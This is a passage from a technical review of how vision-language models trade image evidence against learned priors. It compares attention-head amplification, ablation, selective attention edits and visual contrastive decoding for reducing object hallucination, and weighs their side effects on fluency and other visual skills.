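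Ortu and colleagues steered the answers by editing attention at the last position in two groups of 20 heads. They multiplied the attention to image tokens in the image-favouring heads by $1-\lambda$ and the attention to text in the expectation-favouring heads by $1+\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of −0.5 raises the image attention by half and halves the text attention. A positive $\lambda$ does the reverse.

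In LLaVA-NeXT, steering towards the expected answer raised its share from 27% to 74%, while steering towards the image lowered it only to 16%. Part of this difference arises because 73% of answers were image-based at baseline and could switch to the expected answer, while only 27% could switch the other way. The net switch was 64% of the first group and 41% of the second. In Gemma3, steering towards the expected answer raised its share to 83%, from a baseline reported as 18% in the steering experiment.

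The 41% result is encouraging for steering, but it doesn't isolate the effect of amplification because the same edit also weakened the competing heads. Ortu and colleagues also appear to have chosen the heads and tested them on the same examples.

### Eleven models and two cues

In November 2026, Vankadaru and DuTell published a much broader test of eleven open models with eight architectures and about 3 to 12 billion parameters. The architectures differ in how the image enters the language model. Unlike LLaVA, Fuyu takes in image patches without a vision encoder, and Llama-3.2 keeps image tokens out of the text sequence and processes the image through separate attention layers.

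The study assembled 2,320 conflicts from WHOOPS-AHA and three other datasets. It counted a conflict for a model only if that model favored the expected answer without the image. This left 391 to 425 WHOOPS-AHA conflicts per model.

Each side of a conflict has several accepted answers. Vankadaru and DuTell added up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and took the best answer on each side. If the image's best answer scored higher, they counted an image win, and otherwise a prior win. To track smaller changes inside the model, they used the margin

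$$m = \text{logit}(\text{image's answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{expected answer}),$$

where each logit is the model's score for the answer's first token. An internal intervention reverses a decision if it changes the sign of $m$. If a margin of 0.6 falls by 0.9, for example, an image win becomes a prior win.

Emu3 followed the image in 64% of conflicts between the image and its expectations, the lowest rate, and Idefics2 did so in 82%, the highest. In the three LLaVA-type models, 90% to 99% of the answers that followed the image disappeared when a blank gray image replaced the original, so these answers depended on the picture.

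Vankadaru and DuTell then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the results with

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{image wins}) = a\log\tau - b\,\pi + c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the image and $\pi$ is the strength of the prior, measured as the expected answer's lead without the image. In ten of the eleven models, both weights were reliably above zero, so a clearer image and a weaker prior each made the model more likely to follow the image. The two effects were largely independent. Together they explained only 3% to 10% of the variation (measured as deviance) in new examples, which is too little to predict individual decisions.

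Most of the image's influence came from the object that contradicted the model's expectations. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits in ten models, while turning an equal area elsewhere gray changed it by at most 0.13 logits. When the whole image was heavily blurred, restoring only the object raised the share of cases in which the answer matching the image won by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested. On clean images, however, sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not reliably help any of the nine.

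The problem may be much smaller in frontier models. Vankadaru and DuTell also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on some of the WHOOPS-AHA conflicts. Each model had 41 to 58 items with an outlined object, and its prior overrode the clean image on only two to four of them. The images have been public since 2023, so the models' familiarity with them could partly explain the low counts.

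### Where image evidence reaches the answer

To find where the object's evidence travels, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on the original image and on a grayscale copy, which usually lowers the margin. They then copied the residual stream from the grayscale run into the original run, one group of layers at a time. They did this either at the image tokens or at the position where the model produces its answer. If the copy reproduced the drop in the margin, the evidence was at that place in those layers. In LLaVA-1.5, the shares of the drop were:

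| Layers | Copied at the image tokens | Copied at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100% | 0% |
| 8–11 | 99% | 1% |
| 12–15 | 93% | 11% |
| 16–19 | 79% | 32% |
| 20–23 | 45% | 71% |
| 24–27 | 19% | 88% |
| 28–31 | 7% | 98% |

The two columns had to cross somewhere, because changing the image tokens in the first layers affects everything later, and changing the answer position in the last layers affects the output directly. The experiment measures the depth of the crossing, which fell between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models.

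The crossing came later, at 59% to 82% of depth in the eight models tested, when the comparison used a different picture of the same scene instead of a grayscale copy. In that test, the question's tokens carried at most 4% of the effect in Fuyu but up to 60% in Gemma-3. Scaling heads only at the answer position could therefore miss much of the image's effect in Gemma-3. VHR also scales heads at earlier positions, which might avoid this problem.

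The same heads also support the image's answer when it agrees with the prior. Ablating the 20 heads that most strongly promoted the image's answer lowered the margin by 0.42 to 1.58 logits when the two agreed, compared with 0.71 to 2.01 when they conflicted. This casts doubt on Ortu and colleagues' conclusion, based on unchanged POPE accuracy, that such heads work specifically on conflicts. Accuracy can stay the same even when the margin falls. In Vankadaru and DuTell's test, ablation reversed at most 5.5% of the decisions on agreeing items.

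### Removing twenty heads and amplifying them

Vankadaru and DuTell chose the 20 heads using half of the WHOOPS-AHA conflicts and tested them on the other half. In seven of the eight architectures, replacing these heads' outputs at the answer position with their averages reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. In Gemma-3, replacing the chosen heads' outputs reversed only 1.8%, and many of those heads were in the first layer. Ranking Gemma-3's heads by the estimated effect of removing them instead produced a set that reversed 7.4%.

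They then amplified the heads by tripling each output's deviation from its average. This recovered 12% to 33% of the prior wins in nine models. The table compares these results with ablation and with a second dataset, ViLP. The figures in brackets are for the best of five random sets of heads from the same layers:

| Model | Image wins lost to ablation (%) | WHOOPS-AHA prior wins recovered (%) | ViLP prior wins recovered (%) | ViLP image wins lost to amplification (%) |
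|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 25.2 | 32.8 (6.6) | 6.8 (6.0) | 12.3 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 21.1 | 14.6 (6.2) | 9.8 (26.3) | 10.2 |
| Fuyu | 11.5 | 18.1 (4.2) | 18.2 (6.5) | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10.5 | 14.0 (3.5) | 8.0 (4.9) | 8.0 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.7 | 12.5 (2.5) | 7.8 (8.4) | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 7.8 | 20.5 (13.6) | 9.5 (7.9) | 3.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.4 | 15.8 (7.9) | 2.5 (30.0) | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.3 | 14.3 (2.9) | 9.3 (10.1) | 5.3 |
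| Idefics2 | 4.1 | 12.9 (12.9) | 14.2 (12.8) | 5.0 |

On WHOOPS-AHA, the chosen heads beat every random set of heads in eight models and tied with the best random set in Idefics2, which is reasonable evidence that the choice of heads matters. The recovery rates are imprecise because each model had only 31 to 72 prior wins in the test half. For example, LLaVA-1.5's 14% is eight items out of 57, with a 95% interval of 5% to 23%.

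The percentages also depend on how one counts a reversal. In another run on LLaVA-1.5, ablation lowered the average margin by 0.95 logits, close to the 0.88 in the main test, but reversed only 1.3% of image wins, compared with 10.5%. That run used a different scoring rule and its own heads and sample of items. A change in the margin's sign therefore may not always mean a change in the model's actual answer.

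### New questions and ordinary photographs

ViLP has 300 questions, each with two images that contradict the usual answer. On ViLP, the heads chosen on WHOOPS-AHA beat all the random sets in only five of the nine models, and in Emu3, Idefics2 and Llama-3.2 the advantage was less than two percentage points. In LFM2-VL and Gemma-3, the best random set recovered far more answers than the chosen heads. In Gemma-3, amplification moved the margin an average of 12 logits in the wrong direction on the ViLP cases where the prior wins.

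Amplification also made some correct answers wrong. On ViLP, it corrected 13 of the 162 answers in which LLaVA-1.5 had followed its expectations, but spoiled 11 of the 138 in which it had followed the image, a net improvement of two answers in 300. Before running the test, Vankadaru and DuTell had decided that amplification should spoil no more than 2% of the answers that followed the image, measured at the weakest gain that beat amplifying random heads on both datasets. No model met all their conditions.

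They also tried amplifying only when the model seemed likely to give the expected answer. They used the unembedding matrix to convert the residual stream just after the crossing into scores for the two answers, and applied the gain only if the expected answer scored higher. Fuyu was the only model in which this reliably helped on both datasets, raising the share of image wins by 3.1 points on WHOOPS-AHA and 6.0 on ViLP. In Gemma-3, that share fell by 2.0 points on ViLP.

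Vankadaru and DuTell tested models on ordinary photographs from NaturalBench, which pairs each yes/no question with two photographs that have opposite answers. The answer a model gives without an image is therefore right for one photograph and wrong for the other. Three LLaVA-type models were right 69% to 77% of the time when the photograph agreed with their no-image answer, but 40% to 47% when it did not.

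Attention steering moves a model's attention onto the object in question. Steering 20 heads this way raised the margin by 0.82 to 1.45 logits on WHOOPS-AHA, but on the NaturalBench photographs, attention steering changed accuracy on the conflicting items by at most 0.7 points.

One likely reason attention steering failed on NaturalBench is that the "prior" there is mostly a habit of answering yes or no, not knowledge about the object. Another is that about three quarters of the questions in a sample of 300 involved a relation or a second object, so attention to one object may miss part of the evidence. In a separate set of conflicts about relative size, steering attention onto one object lowered the margin in all three models. These failures of attention steering don't show what tripling head outputs would do on photographs.

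Adding a fixed vector to the image tokens raised accuracy on the conflicting photographs by 2.9 to 13.6 points but lowered it on the others by 2.9 to 11.8 points. Overall accuracy fell slightly in all three models, which suggests that the vector mainly changed how often they answered "yes" rather than "no".

### Doubling attention when a model looks again

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) found a much larger benefit in a different situation. The study tested whether models really look again when they write something like "let me check the image again". The researchers let a model reason about an image, replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer, added such a sentence to the model's reasoning, and let it continue. They used 800 pairs of images, mostly from mathematics benchmarks.

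Models usually failed to notice the change. Shi and colleagues then doubled the attention to image tokens in every head and layer while the model wrote its continuation. The table shows accuracy in percent for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Version | No swap | Image swapped | Swapped, attention doubled | Swapped, user asks the model to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking (trained to reason at length) | 76.0 | 36.6 | 54.8 | 67.5 |
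| Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 54.5 | 58.2 |

The Thinking version gained 18.2 points, nearly half of what it had lost, and the Instruct version gained 7.9. A separate user message asking the model to re-examine the image worked better in both versions and required no access to the model's internals. Attention to the image also rose more after the user's message than after the model's own sentence.

The two studies' results are compatible because the wrong answers come from different sources. On WHOOPS-AHA, they come from what the model learned in training. In the swap test, they come from the reasoning about the old image, which is still in the context. Accuracy fell as Shi and colleagues kept more of this reasoning. Doubling attention to the image directly reduces the relative weight of the old text, but it has no such direct effect on knowledge stored in the feed-forward networks. This explanation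 is plausible, but neither study tested it.

Vankadaru and DuTell showed that text in the context can compete strongly with an image. Before the prompt, they put a sentence with the expected answer, like "Normally, the wolf is howling at the moon." Three LLaVA-type models then followed the image in 16% to 19% of cases, down from about 74%. This drop was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as expected from the change in the prior alone.

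The operations also differ greatly. Vankadaru and DuTell changed the outputs of 20 heads at one position, while Shi and colleagues changed attention in all heads for every token of the continuation. A reasoning model can also use many of those tokens to detect the mismatch and revise its answer, whereas a model completing a sentence has to get it right almost immediately. Finally, the swap had lowered the Thinking version's score by 39 points, so there was far more to recover.

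The 18.2 points are a less certain measure of the method's general value. Shi and colleagues report the result for one model size and include no comparison in which they doubled attention to other tokens. They also don't report whether doubling attention makes answers worse when the image hasn't changed.

### Why is removing image influence easier than restoring it?

Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that it is far easier to push a model away from the image than towards it. This is partly due to the design of the test. A conflict counts only if the expected answer wins without an image, so removing all the visual information is bound to make that answer win. The model's prior is in its weights, so there is no equally simple way to remove it.

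At the level of individual heads, the percentages don't show the asymmetry clearly. In eight of the nine models, the share of prior wins that tripling the heads recovered was larger than the share of image wins that ablation removed. But the two operations differ in strength, because ablation removes a head's deviation from its average once, while tripling adds it two more times.

It is fairer to compare the two operations on the same items. On LLaVA-1.5's prior wins, ablation lowered the margin by about 0.3 logits and tripling raised it by 0.10, so per unit of head output, removal had about six times the effect of amplification. This is direct evidence of an asymmetry, but only for the average margin in one model.

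Several explanations are possible, with different amounts of evidence:

- **The evidence has already arrived.** Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that a clean image has already delivered the object's evidence, so a clearer object adds nothing. The experiments with sharpened and restored objects support this for changes to the image. Applying it to head amplification is conjecture, because a gain can raise a head's output beyond what any image would produce.
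- **The prior has no separate switch.** They tested whether the prior occupies its own set of directions at the answer position, using 256 directions in three LLaVA-type models. Setting these to their average reversed 21% to 33% of prior wins, but directions taken from runs with images did almost as well, at 19% to 25%. The test therefore found no way to turn down the prior separately, although a smaller or differently chosen set of directions might still exist.
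- **The heads write the wrong thing in the hard cases.** Tripling a head also strengthens its mistakes. In Gemma-3, the average margin on WHOOPS-AHA's prior wins fell by 0.38 logits even though 15.8% of them switched to the image, so other items must have moved towards the prior. Whether the heads had misread those images is untested.
- **Normalisation gives diminishing returns.** In the earlier example with a residual stream of (10, 3), removing the head lowers the cosine from 0.29 to 0, while tripling it raises the cosine to 0.67. The added copies have about two thirds of the effect of the removed one. If real heads behave similarly, this contributes to the asymmetry but is far too small to explain a sixfold difference.

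The asymmetry can also go the other way, with the model's prior knowledge easier to disrupt than its use of the image. When Lietzow and colleagues asked for the usual colour of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, the models gave it only 18% to 56% of the time, compared with 92% to 96% when the objects had their normal colours. Removing a few heads switched most of the correct answers about recoloured objects to the colour in the picture.

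This suggests that disrupting an answer that depends on a small set of heads is easier than strengthening its competitor. Yu and colleagues similarly found that reversing one memory head in a text model had a much larger effect than amplifying a head that used the prompt. Weakening the heads that carry the prior may therefore correct these conflicts better than amplifying the heads that carry the image. Ortu and colleagues did both at once when they steered the model, so their result cannot separate the two effects.

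## What happens to fluency and other abilities?

Because amplifying some heads reduces the share of everything else in the residual stream, a large enough gain must eventually damage the text. What matters is how much room there is between a gain that helps and one that harms. He and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by running VHR at several gains, where a gain of 1 is the unmodified model:

| Gain | CHAIR-S (%) | CHAIR-I (%) | Words per caption |
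|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.28 | 21.04 | 86 |
| 0.5 | 55.80 | 17.32 | 84 |
| 1 | 49.68 | 14.32 | 83 |
| 2 | 33.32 | 9.71 | 81 |
| 3 | 27.04 | 8.68 | 88 |
| 4 | 3.64 | 2.01 | 145 |

Weakening the selected heads with gains below 1 made invented objects more common. This suggests that the heads, as a group, help keep captions accurate, although weakening a random half of the heads might also do some harm.

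Raising the gain from 1 to 2 lowered CHAIR-S by 16 points, and raising it to 3 lowered it by another 6. Normalisation would help explain why the second increase had less effect. But raising the gain from 3 to 4 lowered CHAIR-S by 23 points, while the captions grew by more than half. He and colleagues conclude that the excessive gain disrupted the model's behaviour and made the metric unreliable. Taken at face value, the score would mean that the model was writing much longer captions with almost no errors.

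### How bad text gets a good score

A caption like "The image shows a scene, and the scene in the image is a nice scene" names none of the 80 object types that CHAIR checks, so it can't contain an invented one. A model that writes only such sentences gets a perfect CHAIR-S of 0%, however long its captions are.

The two CHAIR scores give a rough idea of how many objects the captions named. Every caption that counts towards CHAIR-S has at least one invented object, so

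$$\text{objects per caption} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{CHAIR-S}}{\text{CHAIR-I}}.$$

This minimum is 3.5 objects for the unmodified model, 3.4 at a gain of 2, 3.1 at a gain of 3 and 1.8 at a gain of 4. The true number is close to the minimum if captions with one invented object rarely contain a second, which is plausible at a gain of 4 because so few captions have any. In that case, the model named perhaps two objects in 145 words at a gain of 4, compared with at least 3.5 in 83 words when unmodified. That would fit captions that mostly no longer describe the picture. He and colleagues do not show these captions, so this remains an estimate.

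Choosing the gain that minimises CHAIR would mean picking 4, the worst setting in the table. Caption length helps detect the problem here, but it would miss a model that wrote 80 words of vague text, so the share of real objects mentioned is a better check.

The safe range of gains is also uncertain. In the sweep on LLaVA-1.5, the text broke down somewhere between gains of 3 and 4, and He and colleagues report no sweep for the other two models. The limit probably differs between models, because their head outputs differ in size.

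### Quality at a gain of 2

The results at VHR's normal gain are more reassuring. GPT-4o rated answers to the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench out of ten, without and with VHR:

| Model | Accuracy | Detail | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 4.92 → 5.25 | 5.02 → 5.12 | 6.72 → 6.73 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.02 → 6.33 | 6.10 → 6.22 | 7.40 → 7.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 5.38 → 5.78 | 6.75 → 6.70 | 7.90 → 7.83 |

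Naturalness covers sentence structure, word choice, flow and awkward phrasing. Its largest change was a fall of 0.07, a total of four rating points across 60 answers, while accuracy rose by a total of 19 to 24 points. VHR at a gain of 2 therefore doesn't seem to make typical answers noticeably less fluent.

But an average over 60 answers can hide rare failures. If one answer fell from an 8 to a 4 and the other 59 stayed the same, the average would drop by the same 0.07. Even if none of the 60 answers went badly wrong, the true failure rate could be up to about 5%. GPT-4o also rated both answers together, so their order may have affected the ratings. The prompt told it to ignore the order, but He and colleagues do not mention swapping the answers to check.

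The choice of layers also affects text quality. When He and colleagues amplified heads in more and more of LLaVA-1.5's final layers, hallucination kept falling until they reached the last 14 of 32. Adding more layers made the text worse and no longer reduced hallucination effectively, possibly because the amplification compounds from layer to layer.

Amplifying the second layer made results unstable on harder benchmarks, but He and colleagues do not name those benchmarks or give figures, so the risk is hard to judge. A cautious user could leave this layer unamplified, but on LLaVA-1.5 that would lose about half of the reduction in CHAIR-S.

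None of these tests would reveal a moderate loss in other skills. CHAIR and POPE measure whether the model is right about which common objects are present, and 60 varied questions are too few to detect a drop of a few points in reading text, counting, arithmetic or following a long list of instructions. The tests also don't cover long conversations, questions that need no image, or whether the model still refuses harmful requests, which steering can also affect.

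### The cost of steering in text models

Research on text models had already shown that steering heads can have side effects. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether an answer was true. They then picked the heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifted their outputs in the direction associated with truth. If $A$ is the output of a selected head, the new output is

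$$A + \alpha\sigma\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Unlike a gain, this adds the same vector whatever the input.

A model can avoid every falsehood by answering "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The intervention raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Li, Patel and colleagues also measured cross-entropy on ordinary web text, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the correct next token. It rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 11.5% to 9.0%.

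The harm was therefore moderate, and it affected text that had nothing to do with misconceptions. Readers may have noticed little difference, since the style of the answers did not change drastically. Li, Patel and colleagues also found that a stronger intervention made answers more truthful but less helpful, and they recommend that users set the strength according to their needs.

These figures can't predict how much head amplification would harm fluency or other abilities, because it is a different operation. But the same measurement would work well here. Researchers could run an amplified model on captions written by people and check whether it gives the correct next words lower probability than the unamplified model does. This would detect a general loss of language ability long before the model's own captions visibly broke down.

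Huang (2026) reviews 116 works in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* and argues for separate measures, because an answer can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or correct but uninformative, and a method can raise its accuracy by answering fewer questions. For captions, this means reporting at least the share of invented objects, the share of real objects mentioned and some measure of language quality.

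### Interference between visual skills

Heads that carry image information usually have more than one function, so amplifying them to reduce mentions of objects that aren't in the image may affect other visual abilities. The clearest example is reading text in images (optical character recognition, or OCR).

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) placed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. They scored each head by how strongly its output alone promoted the written word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% of heads with averages, the models could no longer do the task. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers hurt transcription less.

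These heads also contribute to describing objects. When Feucht and colleagues forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers", and when they forced them to attend to a branch, it answered "branch". In normal use, the heads' attention also changes with the question. Two of the highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-VL-2B attended to a subtitle when the model was asked for a transcription, but to a cartoon mouse when it was asked about the animal.

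Amplifying heads that respond to both written words and objects would strengthen the influence of both. For example, if a photograph shows a toaster with a sticker that reads "fridge" and the heads attend to the sticker, amplifying them could make the model more likely to answer "fridge", which is wrong even though it comes from the image. Nobody appears to have tested head amplification on pictures like this.

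Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, found evidence that text reading can also compete with other skills. They ran models on photographs containing text and on copies with the text painted over, then took the difference in the residual stream. A few directions accounted for most of this difference. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction explained 72.9% of its variance in one layer. They removed these directions from the stream by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along each direction $p_i$:

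$$h' = h - \sum_i (h \cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

This greatly reduced the models' ability to read text. The table shows what happened to accuracy, in percent, on three tests of other skills:

| Model | Counting | Spatial relations | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
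| Phi-4 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

Counting improved in four of the five models, but spatial reasoning worsened in all five. Steinberg and Gal suggest that text reading competes with other visual information for room in the residual stream. They appear to have picked the settings in the table after seeing the results. Still, 9 of the 12 settings they list for Qwen3-VL-4B improved counting, so the counting gain in that model is unlikely to be pure luck.

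The size of the side effects is much harder to predict. In Qwen3-VL-4B, removing five directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy on general questions from 75% to 62%. Removing five at each of layers 17 to 19 instead raised it from 75% to 76%.

Steinberg and Gal also switched off the 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that most favoured text regions over the background. Text reading fell by 8.2 points and counting rose by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads instead lowered counting by an average of 6.8 points. If text-reading heads interfere with counting, amplifying them could make counting worse. VHR might well select some of them, because its only criterion is that a head's output changes when the image is removed.

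One set of heads and gains may therefore not suit every task. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, the heads found for even closely related tasks were partly different. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, search for important heads separately for question answering, text reading, captioning and image-to-text retrieval, using the same images for all four. They use these heads to find important units in the feed-forward networks, then learn scaling factors for those units separately for each task. This improved performance on all four tasks in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Per-task tuning is practical for a system that only reads receipts, but much less so for a general assistant, which would first have to recognise what kind of task it has.

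### Intervening only when the image is needed

The main response to these problems is to intervene selectively. Many words, such as "of" or "the", hardly depend on the image, so strengthening visual information there helps little and may harm the sentence. *Conscious Gaze* (Bu, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) intervenes when the combined effect of the image and text differs between likely next words. *See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes when the model is uncertain. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on heads whose image and text inputs push the next word in opposite directions.

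On LLaVA-1.5, the methods had the following effects. The studies used different decoding settings and caption limits, so the sizes of the improvements are only roughly comparable:

| Method | CHAIR-S (%) | Caption limit (tokens) | Time per token, relative to the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Gaze | 54.2 → 51.5 | 512 | about 1.3 |
| Context-aware intervention, attention edit only | 56.6 → 43.6 | 128 | 1.03 |
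| Causal route gating | 52.8 → 34.2 | 512 | 2.27 |

**Conscious Gaze** provides the most direct evidence on fluency. For each of the 40 to 60 most likely next words, it computes the model's score $\ell_y$ with the image and text, with only one of them, and with neither. It combines the four scores into an interaction value:

$$I_y = \ell_y(\text{image, text}) - \ell_y(\text{image}) - \ell_y(\text{text}) + \ell_y(\text{neither}).$$

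If the variance of these values exceeds a threshold, the method increases attention to image tokens in the middle layers for the current position. Suppose the four scores, in the order of the formula, are 9, 4, 5 and 2 for "dog" and 5, 3, 5 and 2 for "cat". The interaction values are then 2 and −1, and their variance is 2.25. This exceeds the threshold of 1.8 used for InstructBLIP, so the method would increase attention to the image.

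The trigger responds to the interaction between image and text, which isn't quite the same as how much the image matters. If the scores were 9, 6, 5 and 2 for "dog" and 5, 2, 5 and 2 for "cat", both interaction values would be 0 and the method would do nothing. Yet the image decides between the two words, because the text alone gives them the same score.

Bu and colleagues compared this trigger with applying the same attention edit at every word. On InstructBLIP, editing at every word gave a POPE F1 of 82.4, a GPT-4o fluency rating of 5.8 out of ten, and a Distinct-2 score of 0.25. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different, so a low score means repetitive text. With the trigger, F1 was 83.7, Distinct-2 was 0.43, and fluency was 7.0, compared with 7.1 for the unmodified model. In this test, editing at every word caused nearly all the loss of fluency and was also less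 accurate.

The trigger activated the intervention for 48% of tokens. Hallucinations occurred at 24.2% of the points where it was active and 8.1% of the others. If these rates apply to the same tokens, about a quarter of the hallucinations occurred when the method was inactive. The method's benefit was also small for long captions, as the table shows. Bu and colleagues state that performance on four broader benchmarks stayed the same or improved slightly, but they give no scores in the main text.

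**Context-aware intervention**, the method of Lei and colleagues, uses a signal that takes less compute. In each late layer, it converts the residual stream into a prediction of the next word and measures the prediction's entropy, which is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more words. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method increases attention to the image in the next layer, mostly to patches that resemble the current token.

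Context-aware intervention is less selective in practice than it sounds. The best threshold in one test was 0.1, and a prediction split between two words exceeds that once the leading word's probability drops below about 98%. The method also strengthens attention fairly evenly across patches. PAI adds the same fraction of the absolute attention score for every image token, while context-aware intervention sets the fraction to the sigmoid of the cosine similarity. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the fraction can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. A patch with no similarity to the current token still gets 0.5, the strength used for PAI in LLaVA.

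Even so, context-aware intervention's attention edit worked much better than PAI's. Without contrastive decoding, PAI's edit lowered CHAIR-S only from 56.6% to 54.8%, while context-aware intervention lowered it to 43.6%. Restricting the edit to uncertain points in late layers may explain much of this difference. On InstructBLIP, however, the full method with contrastive decoding lowered CHAIR-S by only 1.4 points in captions of up to 128 tokens.

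Lei and colleagues tested other abilities using four parts of MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. These parts cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects. On LLaVA-1.5, the attention edit raised the total from 588 to 608 out of 800, while PAI's lowered it to 582. The gain is evidence against a general loss of visual ability, but these questions don't test reading, reasoning or fluency.

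An uncertainty trigger also misses confident mistakes. Lei and colleagues describe a case where LLaVA-1.5 mentioned a plane that was not in the image while entropy was below the threshold in several layers. This limitation is serious if the language prior is strong, because the model may then be confident for the wrong reason.

**Causal route gating** separates the image and text parts of each head's output. It uses a gradient to estimate how much each part raises or lowers the score of the model's next word. If the two parts have opposite effects, the method may reduce the text part, but it leaves the image part unchanged.

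Suppose the model is about to write "fridge" when the image shows a toaster. In one head, the image part lowers the word's log-probability by 0.3, but the text part raises it by 0.8. The image accounts for $0.3/(0.3+0.8)$, or about 27%, of the two effects' combined size. The method ranks conflicting heads by this share and picks the lowest, around 11 heads for LLaVA-1.5's captions. When the text supports the word and the image opposes it, the method multiplies the text part by a number between 0 and 0.5. In the opposite case, it uses a milder factor between 0.5 and 1.

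Cheng and colleagues give unusually good evidence that the improvement didn't come from the models saying less. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of real objects mentioned stayed about the same (77.3% to 77.8%), and captions grew from 93 to 98 tokens. On Qwen-VL-Chat, CHAIR-S fell from 50.2% to 32.4%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 76.4% to 81.6%. LLaVA-1.5's total MME score rose from 1,640 to about 1,897, and it improved in almost all categories. The full MME test includes text reading, common sense and calculation, which the four-part version leaves out.

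It is less clear that the method works by resolving conflicts. Damping only the text that supported the current word against the image lowered CHAIR-S to 34.7%, and damping only the text that opposed a word supported by the image lowered it almost as much, to 35.2%. The second operation should make the current word more likely, so it is hard to see why it would remove objects the image doesn't support. Perhaps reducing the influence of text in these heads helps regardless of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues also chose the number of heads and the damping schedule separately for each benchmark, which would not be possible in deployment.

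The researchers acknowledge that weakening the influence of text can make descriptions less rich when the image is unclear or the task benefits from general knowledge. They also don't expect the method to correct errors in perception, text reading or multi-step reasoning. The method attempts to intervene at every token, but limiting it to object words worked about as well, so many of the other interventions are probably unnecessary.

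Of the three methods, two edit attention and the third reduces the influence of text. None amplifies whole head outputs. Vankadaru and DuTell tested a conditional gain, but it reliably helped only one model, Fuyu. A trigger can avoid amplification on words that don't need it, but when it activates, the amplified heads must still carry the right information.

VHR keeps its heads fixed to avoid mixing stored keys and values from differently modified versions of the model. Conscious Gaze and causal route gating both change their interventions from word to word and still reduce hallucination, so such mixing isn't always harmful. A version of VHR that switches its gains on and off is therefore worth testing. VHR currently makes its second run, without the image, only once. Continuing that run alongside the answer could signal when to switch the gains, but would add roughly one extra pass per word.

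## How does it compare with contrastive decoding?

Contrastive decoding runs a model twice for every word, once normally and once with a handicap, and favours the words whose scores drop under the handicap. Most studies compare head amplification with visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which uses random noise in the image as the handicap. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. When they added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the model leaned towards "yellow" and "green". The noisy run therefore gives a rough estimate of the language prior, which VCD subtracts.

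### How VCD picks a word

Let $\ell(w)$ be the score of word $w$ with the clear image and $\ell'(w)$ its score with the noisy one. VCD picks the next word using

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell(w) - \alpha\,\ell'(w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 1. Suppose a photograph of a kitchen shows a toaster but no fridge, and the model is about to name an appliance:

| Word | Clear image | Noisy image | VCD score |
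|---|---|---|---|
| fridge | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| toaster | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| cactus | −1.0 | −9.0 | 7.0 |

If "fridge" and "toaster" were the only two words, "fridge" would have a probability of 62% without VCD. The noise barely lowers its score, because a fridge is likely in a kitchen anyway, but it lowers the score of "toaster" by 1.5. After the subtraction, "toaster" leads with 69%.

The third row shows why VCD also needs a plausibility rule. "Cactus" scores very low in both runs, but without the rule VCD would choose it because the noise lowers its score most. The rule discards every word whose probability with the clear image is less than a tenth of the top word's. "Cactus" has about 0.25% of the probability of "fridge", so it is discarded.

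This rule also limits what VCD can correct. If the model gives a hallucinated word a probability above about 91%, no other word can reach a tenth of that, so VCD has to pick the hallucinated word.

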